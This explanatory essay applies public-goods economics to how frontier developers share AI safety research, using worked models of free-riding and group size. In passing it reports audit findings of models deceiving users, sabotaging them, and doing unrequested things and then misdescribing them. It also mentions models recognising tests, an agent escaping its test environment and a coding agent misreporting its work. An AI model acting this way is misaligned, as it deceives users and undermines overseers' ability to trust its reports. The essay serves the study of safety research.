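# Free-riding on shared AI safety research: few developers versus many

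## What is shared AI safety research, and why might developers leave it to others?

Shared AI safety research consists of findings, methods, tests and incident reports on AI safety that developers other than the producer can use. A developer here is a company or state project able to build AI systems at or near the frontier, meaning among the most capable of the day. Because one developer's published work can protect all the others, economists expect the same problem as with lighthouses and clean air, where everyone who benefits has a reason to let someone else pay.

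One example is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source program for auditing language models, the systems behind chatbots. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English describing a situation to test. The instruction might say that an AI system in a hospital should find a memo saying administrators will shut down any system that recommends expensive treatments, and should be able to switch off its own monitoring. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the files and software the scene needs, and talks to the model under test over many turns. A "judge" model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user. Anthropic ran the first release on 14 models with 111 such instructions and found worrying rates of deception in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and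 Grok 4 stood out again for doing things nobody had asked for and then misdescribing them when questioned.

Less than three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in April, reported an alignment audit (a check for behaviour that a model's makers and users did not intend) using an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". The audit covered sabotage, cooperation with misuse and the encouragement of users' delusions. To test for lying, xAI used a separate public dataset called MASK. In the sabotage scenarios, the new model subverted its user at a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for Grok 4. xAI also borrowed a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Anthropic, a manipulation game from OpenAI, and a way of training refusals that it called similar in spirit to one OpenAI researchers had published.

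Anthropic released Petri because it wanted more people to audit models, and it had built the tool on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Using shared tools this way isn't cheating, but too little such work may get made when anyone can use it.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples of the four resulting types. An oil reserve is a private good, because use depletes it and its owner can keep others out. Use also depletes ocean fish stocks, but it is hard to keep anyone from fishing them. A satellite network is a club good, because one more user takes nothing from the rest but the operator can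 exclude non-members. A stable climate is a public good, because use does not diminish it and nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it.

Petri, once released, is a public good. Two arrangements from September 2026 look more like club goods, because the partners could withhold their findings from other developers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported an OpenAI executive's statement that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that the two companies were still negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

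Free-riding means contributing less to a shared good because others' contributions will benefit you anyway. The temptation to free-ride depends partly on the spillover, the share of the benefit from one developer's research that reaches its rivals. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each fund one safety project. A project costs 6 and is worth 4 to each developer, whoever funds it, so the spillover is complete. The two projects are on different questions, so the second is worth as much as the first.

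| | B funds its project | B funds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds its project** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| **A funds nothing** | A gains 4, B loses 2 | both get 0 |

If B funds its project, A gets 4 by doing nothing and 2 by joining in. If B funds nothing, A gets 0 by doing nothing and loses 2 by going alone. Either way, A does better by 2 if it keeps its money, because its own project costs 6 and brings it only 4. B is in the same position, so neither pays. Yet one project would give the two developers a combined benefit of 8 for a cost of 6, a joint gain of 2, and two projects would leave each developer 2 better off. The result is under-provision, meaning supply below the level that would maximise the developers' joint benefit. The table leaves out people outside the two companies, who would also be safer, so the shortfall is larger from the public's point of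 view.

If the project were worth 7 to A, A would pay for it alone and B would benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson, whose theory of group size starts from cases like this, called a group with such a member "privileged". With the original numbers, A might instead withhold the finding until B paid 3 towards it, leaving each ahead by 1. This is the club solution, and it has a particular drawback when the good is safety. Excluding a third developer saves the members nothing, since a copy of the finding is free, and an accident at the excluded laboratory may also harm people elsewhere.

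Anthropic did pay for Petri, most likely because, in terms of the example, the tool was worth more than 6 to Anthropic alone. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because Anthropic built the tool for its own use, it gave up relatively little by releasing it. Free-riding is a greater threat to work that no single developer could justify by its own needs.

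### How freely different kinds of safety work spread

"Safety work" covers things that travel very differently, and the table above fits only some of them.

| Kind of work | Example | Can the producer withhold it? | What a rival needs in order to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | A recipe for training refusals | Only until publication | Staff who can reproduce it |
| Open tests and tools | Petri, Inspect | Only until release | Computing power to run them |
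| Incident reports | An account of how an AI agent escaped its test environment | Yes, and easily | Time to read them |
| Tacit know-how | A feel for which test scenarios a model will see through | Yes; it stays with the staff | The people who have it |
| Safety practice | Monitoring, tests that can block a release, going slower | There is nothing to hand over | To do the same itself |

Published methods come closest to the textbook public good. Blomquist and colleagues observe that intellectual property rules may delay the spread of a new technique, but that in a field used to open preprints the knowledge eventually influences everyone's work. By contrast, the computing power, money and skilled people that research needs are scarce, so one project's use of them leaves less for others.

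Open tools are public goods that need continued maintenance. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote old scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible moves. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test-awareness by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic later released a third version, with an add-on that runs tests inside the software a model would meet in real use, and handed further development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that no AI laboratory would control it. This work needs continued funding, and each user can hope that others will provide it.

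Incident reports are the easiest to suppress, since outsiders may never learn about the incident. Publishing one can also embarrass the developer and perhaps lead to a lawsuit. But once a report is out, any number of developers can learn from it.

Tacit know-how is what people can do but have not written down. Some of it can become a public good if someone makes the effort to write it down. For example, Anthropic described how early versions of its auditor failed, such as by browbeating the model under test or giving up after one refusal, and competitors who read this can avoid those mistakes. The rest is closer to a private good, because it spreads only when people change employers, and an engineer who works for one laboratory is unavailable to the others.

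Safety practice is what a developer does to make its own systems safe, and it does not make other developers' systems safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several examples. The company checks its new model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools on behalf of customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It requires successive versions of the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely, and it paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. Rivals can copy the design of these measures from the published card, but they have to apply them to their own models to get the same benefit. OpenAI's monitoring protects everyone, rivals included, from GPT-6 Astra, but it does nothing to make Grok or Gemini safer.

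### Free-riding is not racing

The complaint that developers "underinvest in safety" covers two problems. One is free-riding, which leaves the world with too little shared knowledge. The other is racing, in which a developer knows what would be safer, perhaps because a competitor has published it, but skips the step to save time. Economists have built separate models of such races, in which the harm comes from the prize for finishing first.

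Free-riders and racers also respond differently to what rivals do. A free-rider does less safety research when others do more, because it can use their results, while a racer cuts corners when others do less, for fear of falling behind. More research funding would help with free-riding but do little about racing, because even a complete and free library of safety methods is of little use to a developer that will not take the three months needed to apply them.

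xAI's later conduct illustrates the gap between having a method and using it, though it does not prove haste. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, the section on the model's behavioural tendencies has two tests, one for honesty under pressure and one for sycophancy. There is no alignment audit of the kind xAI had reported in April. The company may have run one and left it out, and it gave no reason either way. Still, Petri was as free in August as it had been in the spring, so the price of knowledge cannot explain the difference.

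Using a free tool still takes work. Testing one model with Petri 2.0 involves 362 simulated conversations and 1,086 scores, before anyone reads a transcript or fixes a problem. Little compels a developer to do this work. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document describing how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. They also noted that most risk management remained voluntary. The frameworks are shared knowledge that any competitor may read and imitate, but following one is a company's own practice.

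### AI safety as a global public good

The most direct attempt to apply this economics to AI is a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and their colleagues, published through the Oxford Martin School in March 2025. They conclude, with qualifications, that AI safety is a *global* public good, meaning that its benefits cross borders, as those of climate stability and disease control do. Safety knowledge mostly has the right properties, but the tools and skills needed to apply it often do not. On their account, companies under-provide safety because they bear its costs privately and cannot capture all of its benefits. The paper notes that its sixteen authors do not all agree with every point.

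Blomquist and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean both knowledge and practice, so their chapter discusses free-riding and racing together. Their argument about knowledge that others can use for free concerns free-riding. Their argument that a state may hold back on safety for fear that its competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI concerns racing. Both points seem right, but they call for different remedies.

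The paper identifies three difficulties with the framing. The first is that calling safety a shared good can suggest that everyone is responsible for it, when a handful of companies and states have most of the power to secure it. The paper suggests building up from national and regional rules, so that it stays clear who is accountable for what.

The second is that safety work and capability work are hard to separate, which bears most directly on whether developers will share. The authors think some work separates cleanly, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Other work does not, including research on aligning advanced models, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and anything that makes a model more reliable, since a reliable model is also a better product. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside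 a model, appears on both sides, as research that might enable riskier applications and as something developers could credibly separate from capabilities. Petri would also be hard to place, since it is a testing protocol that needs a capable model to run it. Where the line is this unclear, a developer can decline to publish by saying the finding would strengthen its rivals, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that is the real reason.

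The third is fairness between countries. States that mostly use AI built elsewhere may fear that safety requirements will slow their development, much as poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would. This matters for treaties, but has less to do with whether one frontier laboratory leaves safety research to another.

Companies may invest less in safety if they come to expect that they must pay for every safety advance themselves and then give it away. This concern, also raised in the paper, runs counter to its framing.

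### Who the developers are

The number of powerful AI developers in late 2026 depends on the cutoff used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models, with xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, close behind. The main Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, mostly release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested frontier models for misbehaviour, using models only from these six developers.

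The ranking of developers shifts. In August, xAI reported results from a test of very long software projects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 48.1%, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5 at 50.0% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 42.5%, while xAI's own Grok 4.6 completed 31.9%. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later. Open weights also complicate the count of developers, because a laboratory that publishes its model cannot monitor the copies other people run, so part of the safety practice falls to whoever downloads it.

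"Few" can thus mean the three leaders or the group of six, and the twelve companies with recent safety frameworks can reasonably represent "many". None of these counts includes a state project. If Olson was right about group size, the supply of shared research should depend a good deal on whether the true number is nearer to three or to twelve.

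## Does shared research shrink as the number of developers grows?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that as a group grows, it supplies less of a good that its members share, falls further short of the best amount, and becomes less likely to supply even a little. His cases included trade unions, lobbies and cartels. Later writers have mostly agreed that large groups fall further short, but many deny that they must supply less in total. Twelve AI laboratories, for example, might publish more safety research than three would and still be further from having enough.

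### Olson's three kinds of group

Olson compared what one member gains from a shared good with what the good costs. Suppose a safety project costs 6 and is worth 24 in total to all developers, who share the gain equally. With three developers, each gains 8, so any one of them would pay the full cost rather than go without. With six developers each gains 4, and with twelve each gains 2, so none would pay for the project alone. In general, a member will pay the full cost if its share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by the total gain, which is a quarter in this example. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged".

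In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough for each member to notice whether the others contribute. Six developers could pay 1 each for the project and come out 3 ahead. If one stopped paying, the other five would have to pay 1.2 each, and they might stop too. A member who foresees this may keep paying. Olson thought such a group might or might not get the good, and would need at least some tacit coordination to get it.

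A "latent" group is so large that no one member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson's example was a company with thousands of shareholders. If one shareholder works to remove a bad manager, nearly all the benefit goes to the others, so most shareholders do nothing. Olson held that such a group gets no shared good unless someone coerces the members or gives contributors a private reward, which he called a "selective incentive".

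Frontier AI developers are a privileged group for research that one laboratory needs badly enough to do it alone, and an intermediate group for other research. They are not a latent group, whether there are three of them or twelve, because they read each other's papers and can see who publishes.

Olson also thought that larger groups find it harder to organise. If each pair of developers needs its own agreement, three developers need 3, six need 15 and twelve need 66. OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating one such agreement in September 2026. A joint body would avoid the need for separate agreements, but its members would still have to agree on who pays what.

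### Adding developers and dividing a market

In a small model, the effect of adding developers on shared research depends heavily on where they come from. Let G be the total shared research that all developers supply. Each developer values it at v × ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm and v is the developer's stake, or how much the research matters to it. The logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the last, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from 20 to 40. Each unit costs its producer 1.

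One more unit of research adds about v/G to a developer's benefit. A developer that considers only itself therefore funds research until v/G falls to 1, which happens when G equals v. With N developers that have the same stake, the total is still v, because once G reaches v no developer wants to pay for another unit, whoever paid for the earlier ones. But the developers together gain N × v/G from another unit, so the total that maximises their joint benefit is N times v.

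As the number of developers grows, each newcomer may bring its own stake, or the developers may divide a stake of fixed size, as companies do when they compete for the same customers.

| Number of developers | Each has a stake of 30: supply | Each has a stake of 30: joint optimum | They split a stake of 90: supply | They split a stake of 90: joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
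| 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 9 | 90 |

If each new developer adds a stake of 30, the amount of research stays at 30 as the group grows from one developer to ten, while the joint optimum rises tenfold. If the developers instead split a total stake of 90, research falls from 90 with one developer to 30 with three and 9 with ten. Compared with the optimum, the loss of joint benefit is zero, about 39 and about 126, respectively, measured in the same units as the cost of research.

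The model determines the total amount of research but not who supplies it. Three developers with stakes of 30 might supply 10 units each, or one might supply all 30 and the others none, and in both cases no developer would gain by changing its own contribution. Real laboratories in this position would each have a reason to wait to see whether another goes first.

Whether a newcomer reduces what the others get depends partly on the good itself. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) give the example of a university that requires every computer terminal to stand in a shared room. A terminal costs 500 dollars, and in a department of ten it gives its buyer a tenth of full access. The buyer must therefore value full access at more than 5,000 dollars for the purchase to be worthwhile. In a department of a hundred, the figure is 50,000 dollars.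 In this case the cost of serving everyone rises with the number of users, and Olson is right that larger groups do worse.

Oliver and Marwell had also bought a compiler under a licence that covered the whole computer. They put it in a public file because other people's use cost them nothing. They argue that for goods like this the number of other users does not affect anyone's decision to pay, and that larger groups are more likely to get the good because they are more likely to include someone who will buy it.

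In a footnote, Olson described a good so cheap that one member of a small group would pay for it, and imagined millions of people joining the group while the cost stayed the same. The large group would still get the good, though far less of it than would be best. He called this case "empirically trivial", but it is the normal case for published research and free software, whose cost does not depend on the number of users.

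Oliver and Marwell calculated how quickly the chance that someone will fund a shared good rises as a group grows. If one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay to connect a university to an outside network, a site with 10 users has about a 10% chance of being connected, a site with 100 users has about a 60% chance, and a site with 1,000 is almost certain to be connected. By the same arithmetic, if each laboratory had a one in ten chance of being willing to fund a given safety project alone, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 27% with three laboratories, 47% with six and 72% with twelve. The real increase is probably smaller, because laboratories that hire from the same pool of people and read the same papers tend to want the same projects.

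### Unequal stakes

Now suppose that three developers have stakes of 60, 20 and 10 instead of 30 each. The stakes still add up to 90, so the joint optimum is still 90. But supply is 60 instead of 30, and the largest developer pays for all of it, because once 60 units exist, another unit is worth only a third of its cost to the developer with a stake of 20 and a sixth of its cost to the developer with a stake of 10. The loss of joint benefit is about 6.5, compared with about 39 when the stakes are equal.

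Olson called this outcome the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but meant no moral judgement by the word. He thought it might help explain why large countries carry so much of the burden in alliances such as NATO. Bargaining does not easily change this outcome. If the largest developer threatened to cut its research from 60 units to 30 unless the others paid something, it would save 30 but lose about 42 in protection. The other two know this, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

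In this model, the supply of shared research equals the largest developer's stake, however many developers there are. Supply would stay the same if the two smaller companies merged or if nine more small ones appeared, but it would drop from 60 to 30 if the largest company split into two equal halves. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how much research they will share, unless one also knows how unequal their stakes are.

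Inequality also makes it easier for several developers to fund a project together. Oliver and Marwell consider a software package that costs 125 dollars and whose users would contribute 5 dollars on average. If all users are alike, 25 of them must contribute, whatever the size of the group. If willingness to pay follows a bell curve with the same average, the 20 most willing users are enough in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups have more people willing to pay far above the average. With a more lopsided distribution, 15 are enough even in the group of 100. A larger group can therefore find it easier to act, because it has fewer contributors to bring together.

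A developer might have a large stake because it earns a lot from its models or because it thinks the danger is serious, so its stake is not the same as its size. Anthropic paid for Petri and xAI built on it, which looks like the pattern Olson described, but a single case is not enough to tell which reason applied.

### What newcomers' budgets add

In the model above, a developer that receives a free unit of research from a rival cuts its own research by exactly one unit. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, changed this assumption. A developer that receives free research saves money, and it may spend some of the savings on more research. If so, as identical members join a group, each member gives less but total supply rises towards a limit.

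Suppose each developer has 100 units of resources, spends x of them on its own business and puts the rest into shared research. It tries to maximise x^0.8 × G^0.2, where G is again the total from everyone. Each developer then wants G to equal a fifth of the sum of its own 100 units and the other developers' contributions, so one developer alone supplies 20 units.

If a second, identical developer arrived and the first still supplied 20, the second would in effect have 120 to spend. It would want a total of 24, so it would add 4. The first developer, now receiving 4 for free, would want a total of 20.8 and would cut its own supply to 16.8. The second would then raise its supply, and both would keep adjusting until each supplied 11.1, for a total of 22.2.

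| Number of developers | Each supplies | Total supply | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 40 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 23.1 | 60 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 200 |

Total research never reaches 25 units, however many developers join. With these preferences, a developer wants more research only while the total is below a quarter of what it spends on itself. In a very large group, each developer gives almost nothing and keeps nearly all of its 100 units, so the total is just under 25.

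Chamberlin's reply refutes the claim that larger groups always supply less, but the total can grow much more slowly than the joint optimum. Going from three developers to ten raises the total by about 6%, while the share of the joint optimum that they achieve drops from 38% to 12%. The reply also depends on newcomers bringing their own resources. When total resources are fixed at 300 units, a single developer supplies 60, three developers with equal shares supply 23.1 in total, and ten supply 7.3.

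Redistributing resources among developers does not always change the total amount of research. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved in *On the private provision of public goods* that small transfers of wealth among people who already contribute leave the total unchanged. Larger transfers change who contributes, and so change the total. In the example of three developers with 100 units each, if the first gains 10 units and the other two lose 5 each, the first supplies 10 units more, the others supply 5 fewer each, and the total is still 23.1. But if the resources are 200, 60 and 40, the two poorer developers stop contributing and the richest supplies 40 alone. As with unequal stakes, concentration produces more research and leaves one developer to fund all of it. The same reasoning implies that public money for research can displace some of what companies would have spent.

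### When the theory predicts too little giving

Models like these predict that a few members of a large group will fund everything. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, in these models, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Andreoni took this as evidence against the model, at least as an account of charity, because surveys he cited found that more than 85% of American households gave. He concluded that a realistic theory must include motives for giving other than concern for the result.

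Such motives may matter less to companies than to households, though a laboratory can improve its reputation or attract staff by publishing. A different explanation that needs no extra motive may apply better to companies. In *Differentiated Public Goods*, Chung (2024) points out that standard models combine all charities into one shared good, while real donors care about different things.

In Chung's example, two citizens share two goods, X and Y. The first needs two units of X for every unit of Y, and the second needs two units of Y for every unit of X. The first therefore pays only for X and the second only for Y, and the two goods end up in equal supply. At that point the second citizen is short of Y, so another unit of X would be of no use to them. The first citizen's decision about X thus has no side effects for the second, and each good reaches the level that a planner would choose.

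Chung calls this perfect outcome "very extreme". If there are several citizens of the same type, they free-ride on one another. More generally, as a society grows, free-riding overwhelms giving when many people share each cause, but not when the number of causes grows as fast as the number of people.

For AI developers, this suggests counting how many laboratories would want to fund each line of research, rather than how many laboratories there are. Twelve developers that all need the same test for deception have a worse free-riding problem than twelve that each need something different. Makers of open-weight models, for example, have a greater need for safeguards that still work after someone else modifies the model than companies that keep their weights private. Yet laboratories build similar language models and meet many of the same failures, so specialisation can probably reduce free-riding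 but not eliminate it.

### When each further unit costs more

In the models so far, a developer's hundredth unit of research costs the same as its first. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, studied what happens when each further unit of effort costs more than the last. They measured how quickly this cost rises by an elasticity, the percentage by which the cost of the next unit rises when effort rises by 1%. If the total cost is proportional to the square of the effort, the elasticity is 1, so doubling the effort doubles the cost of the next unit.

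Their model concerns rival groups, such as lobbies, that compete for a prize. They proved that if the elasticity is at least 1, a larger group is more likely to win, even when its members must divide the prize among themselves. If the elasticity is lower, larger groups still do better as long as enough of the prize is a shared good, and that shared part can be smaller the closer the elasticity is to 1. Each member of a large group does only a little, while additional effort is still easy.

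Adding rising costs to the logarithmic model gives the same threshold. Suppose N identical developers split a stake of 90 equally, and a developer that supplies g units pays g²/2 in total, so its next unit costs g. If total supply is G, each developer supplies G/N and gains (90/N)/G from another unit. Setting this gain equal to the cost, G/N, cancels N and leaves G² = 90. Total supply is therefore about 9.5 with one, three or ten developers. With constant costs, it fell from 90 to 9 as the number rose from one to ten. The joint optimum still rises, from 9.5 to 16.4 to 30, because spreading the work over more developers makes a given amount of research cheaper, so the shortfall grows here too.

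Esteban and Ray suggest when to expect each extra unit of effort to cost more than the last. Someone who can borrow without limit at a fixed interest rate pays the same for every extra dollar they contribute, but each hour they give makes their remaining hours more valuable. A frontier laboratory may be able to buy more computing power at a fairly steady price, but it cannot quickly hire more people who understand its models well. In the short run, then, several laboratories that each do some safety research may produce more of it than a single laboratory trying to do it all.

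Esteban and Ray's model fits AI less well in two ways. Groups in the model compete with rivals, whereas safety researchers face a difficult problem that no rival group is trying to stop them from solving. The model also leaves out members who would pay for the whole good by themselves, and these members matter most for a tool such as Petri.

### What holds for AI developers

The answer depends most on whether new competitors reduce a developer's own stake in safety research. A developer has at least two reasons to care about this research. First, its own models may misbehave, which could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. This part of its stake depends on its market share, so it shrinks as competitors take some of the market. Second, a disaster at any developer could harm everyone. New competitors don't reduce this part of the stake, and they may increase it by adding another possible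 source of accidents.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's stake consists of 10 units of concern about a general disaster plus an equal share of 90 units of commercial interest. A single developer then has a stake of 100, each of three has 40 and each of twelve has 17.5. In the logarithmic model with constant costs, total supply equals one developer's stake, so it falls steeply as the number of developers grows, while the joint optimum rises from 100 to 120 to 210. If each developer instead has 90 units of concern about disaster and a share of 10 units of commercial interest, supply hardly changes, at 100 with one developer, 93 with three and 91 with twelve. So the more a laboratory funds safety research to make its products reliable, the more additional competitors reduce the supply. If it funds the research mainly from fear of catastrophe, additional competitors matter less,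 even if it gives no weight to its rivals' welfare.

Chamberlin's budget effect applies to a laboratory short of researchers or computing power, which can put part of what it saves back into safety. The effect is weaker for a company that can raise as much money as it likes, because such a company will fund all profitable projects and only those. In either case, total safety research is likely to increase only slightly. Rising costs could do more to increase the total as the number of laboratories grows, at least until the laboratories have had time to hire.

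Like the two-developer example, these models leave out the public, which has a different stake in safety research than in lobbying, one of Olson's main cases. Pecorino (2025) notes in *Group size paradox*, a review of the literature that Olson inspired, that political action is a shared good for members of an interest group but not for society at large. The public may well gain when a lobby seeking a tariff fails to organise, but it loses along with AI developers when they fail to pay for safety research.

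Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the amount that would be best for the group therefore applies to AI developers, except where they specialise in different research. His claim that larger groups also produce less in total holds mainly where adding members reduces the largest stakes. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks are three leaders and nine much smaller firms, they should produce about as much shared research as the three leaders would alone, with more companies using it for free. If the leaders lost so much ground that all twelve had similar stakes, no company would have as strong a reason to fund shared research as the leaders had, and the total would probably fall.

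## Is it enough if one developer solves the problem?

The models above add up every developer's research, so a unit counts the same whoever supplies it. Some shared goods work differently. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users, it does not matter that nine others looked and failed. But if one laboratory releases a model without using the method, that model may still deceive its users, even if the other nine laboratories use it.

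*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules by which individual contributions can set the level of a shared good. The level can be the sum of the contributions (total effort), the largest contribution (best effort) or the smallest (weakest effort). *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts international problems in a similar way. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on total effort, because a tonne less does the same good wherever the cut happens. Asteroid defence depends on the best effort, because one country that can deflect an asteroid protects all the others. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives.

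The three rules create different incentives. Suppose three developers in the earlier logarithmic model each have a stake of 30 and a cost of 1 per unit. Under total effort, they supply 30 units between them, a third of the joint optimum of 90. Under best effort, one developer supplies 30 and the others nothing, and the optimum is again 90. Under weakest effort, a developer that expects the other two to supply 30 each will also supply 30, because supplying less would reduce its own protection. The joint optimum is also 30 each, because all three must supply another unit to raise protection by one, at a total cost of 3 instead of 1.

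Hirshleifer also found, more generally, that weakest effort makes under-provision considerably milder and best effort makes it worse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments that people free-ride least under weakest effort and most under best effort.

The good result for weakest effort depends, however, on what developers expect of each other. If each expects the others to stop at 10 units, it will stop at 10 too. Unequal stakes also lower protection. With stakes of 60, 20 and 10, the developer with the smallest stake limits everyone's protection to 10, although the joint optimum is still 30. Under total effort, the same inequality raised supply from 30 to 60.

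### The case for a best-effort good

AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, applied Barrett's scheme to building safe AI that far surpasses human abilities, and considered projects led by governments rather than companies. It classed the technical problems, such as giving a system the right goals and keeping it under control, as a best-effort good like asteroid defence. At least one country often has reason to pay for such a good on its own, so the group expected a substantial attempt to solve these problems if there were no race.

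The essay put restraint in another of Barrett's classes, "mutual restraint", which also includes the non-use of nuclear weapons. Countries supply this kind of good by not doing something, in this case by not seizing the benefits of advanced AI for themselves or a favoured group. According to the essay, this is much harder to achieve, because each government would fear that its rivals were about to seize the advantage, and this fear could start a race that left too little time for the technical work. The essay's optimistic conclusion about the technical problems therefore depended on countries also solving the problem of restraint.

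That optimism also assumes what Olson called a privileged group, in which one country gains enough to pay for the good alone. Barrett gave examples in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The United States gained enough from polio vaccines to justify the research, and the rest of the world then used them. Vaccines for many tropical diseases do not meet this condition, because the diseases are rare in the countries that could most easily pay for them.

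For AI developers, the condition probably holds for failures that damage a leading company's own products, such as a coding agent that misreports its work. It is less likely to hold for harms that mostly affect others, such as criminals' use of open-weight models, or for problems that appear only when many companies' agents interact.

### Does one laboratory's method work for the rest?

One developer's solution may not be enough, because a safety method that works on its models may not work on another developer's. This differs from deflecting an asteroid, where one country's success protects every country.

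The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. The agents worked on small open models from five families. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Even those models were far smaller than frontier systems, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

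Anthropic had less success transferring a method to one of its commercial models. In its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On small Qwen models, their best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company cautioned that it had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, but it also thought the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

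A method from one frontier developer can also need much rework when another adopts it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for flagging requests for help with cyberattacks. It tested a design that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2025. The design keeps a running average of how suspicious the text looks and uses the highest value, so that a long harmless passage cannot hide a short harmful one.

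On Gemini, this design missed only 1.7% of attacks inside very long prompts, whereas a probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99%. But it raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its overall error, which gave most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, was 8.63%. Google DeepMind's redesigned probe cut this to 2.64%, close to the 2.04% of a full language model doing the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost. The results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Another developer could copy the new design, but it would have to retrain the probe on its own model's activity.

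Finished components are even harder to share. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes an experiment with "safety vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen to make the model safer. A vector from one model fits another only if both have the same internal dimensions, and no two of the models it first examined matched. Two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did match, and each became safer with the other's vector. The smaller model gained more from the larger one's vector than from its own.

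One laboratory's discovery can give the others a good start, but they may have to do a lot of work to benefit from it. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied such intermediate cases, which they called "better shot" goods, where the best contribution matters most but smaller ones still count.

### Waiting for someone else to volunteer

Even if a method would work for everyone and each developer would gain more from it than it costs, each would still prefer that another developer pay for it. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, made this point about states and concluded that best-effort goods, which a single party can supply for everyone, tend to be undersupplied without coordination.

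Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this situation as a game. N developers decide at the same time whether to fund a project that costs C. If at least one does, each developer gets a benefit B, which is larger than C. A developer is better off paying if nobody else will, and keeping its money otherwise. In the two-developer example at the start, by contrast, keeping the money was always better.

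In one kind of solution, one developer funds the research and the others rely on it, but identical developers have no obvious way to decide which one funds it. In the solution where all behave alike, each holds back with some probability q. A developer that funds the research gets B − C. A developer that holds back gets B unless all N − 1 others also hold back, so its expected payoff is B × (1 − q^(N−1)). Developers will leave the choice to chance only if these two amounts are equal, so q^(N−1) = C/B. The probability that nobody funds the research is q^N, or (C/B)^(N/(N−1)).

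If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, a single developer will always pay. The chance that nobody pays is 6% with two developers, 12.5% with three and 21% with ten, and it approaches 25% as the number grows. With three developers, there is also a 50% chance that two or more wastefully pay for the same work.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as the standard model predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, the opposite of what the model predicts. The researchers could explain this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model.

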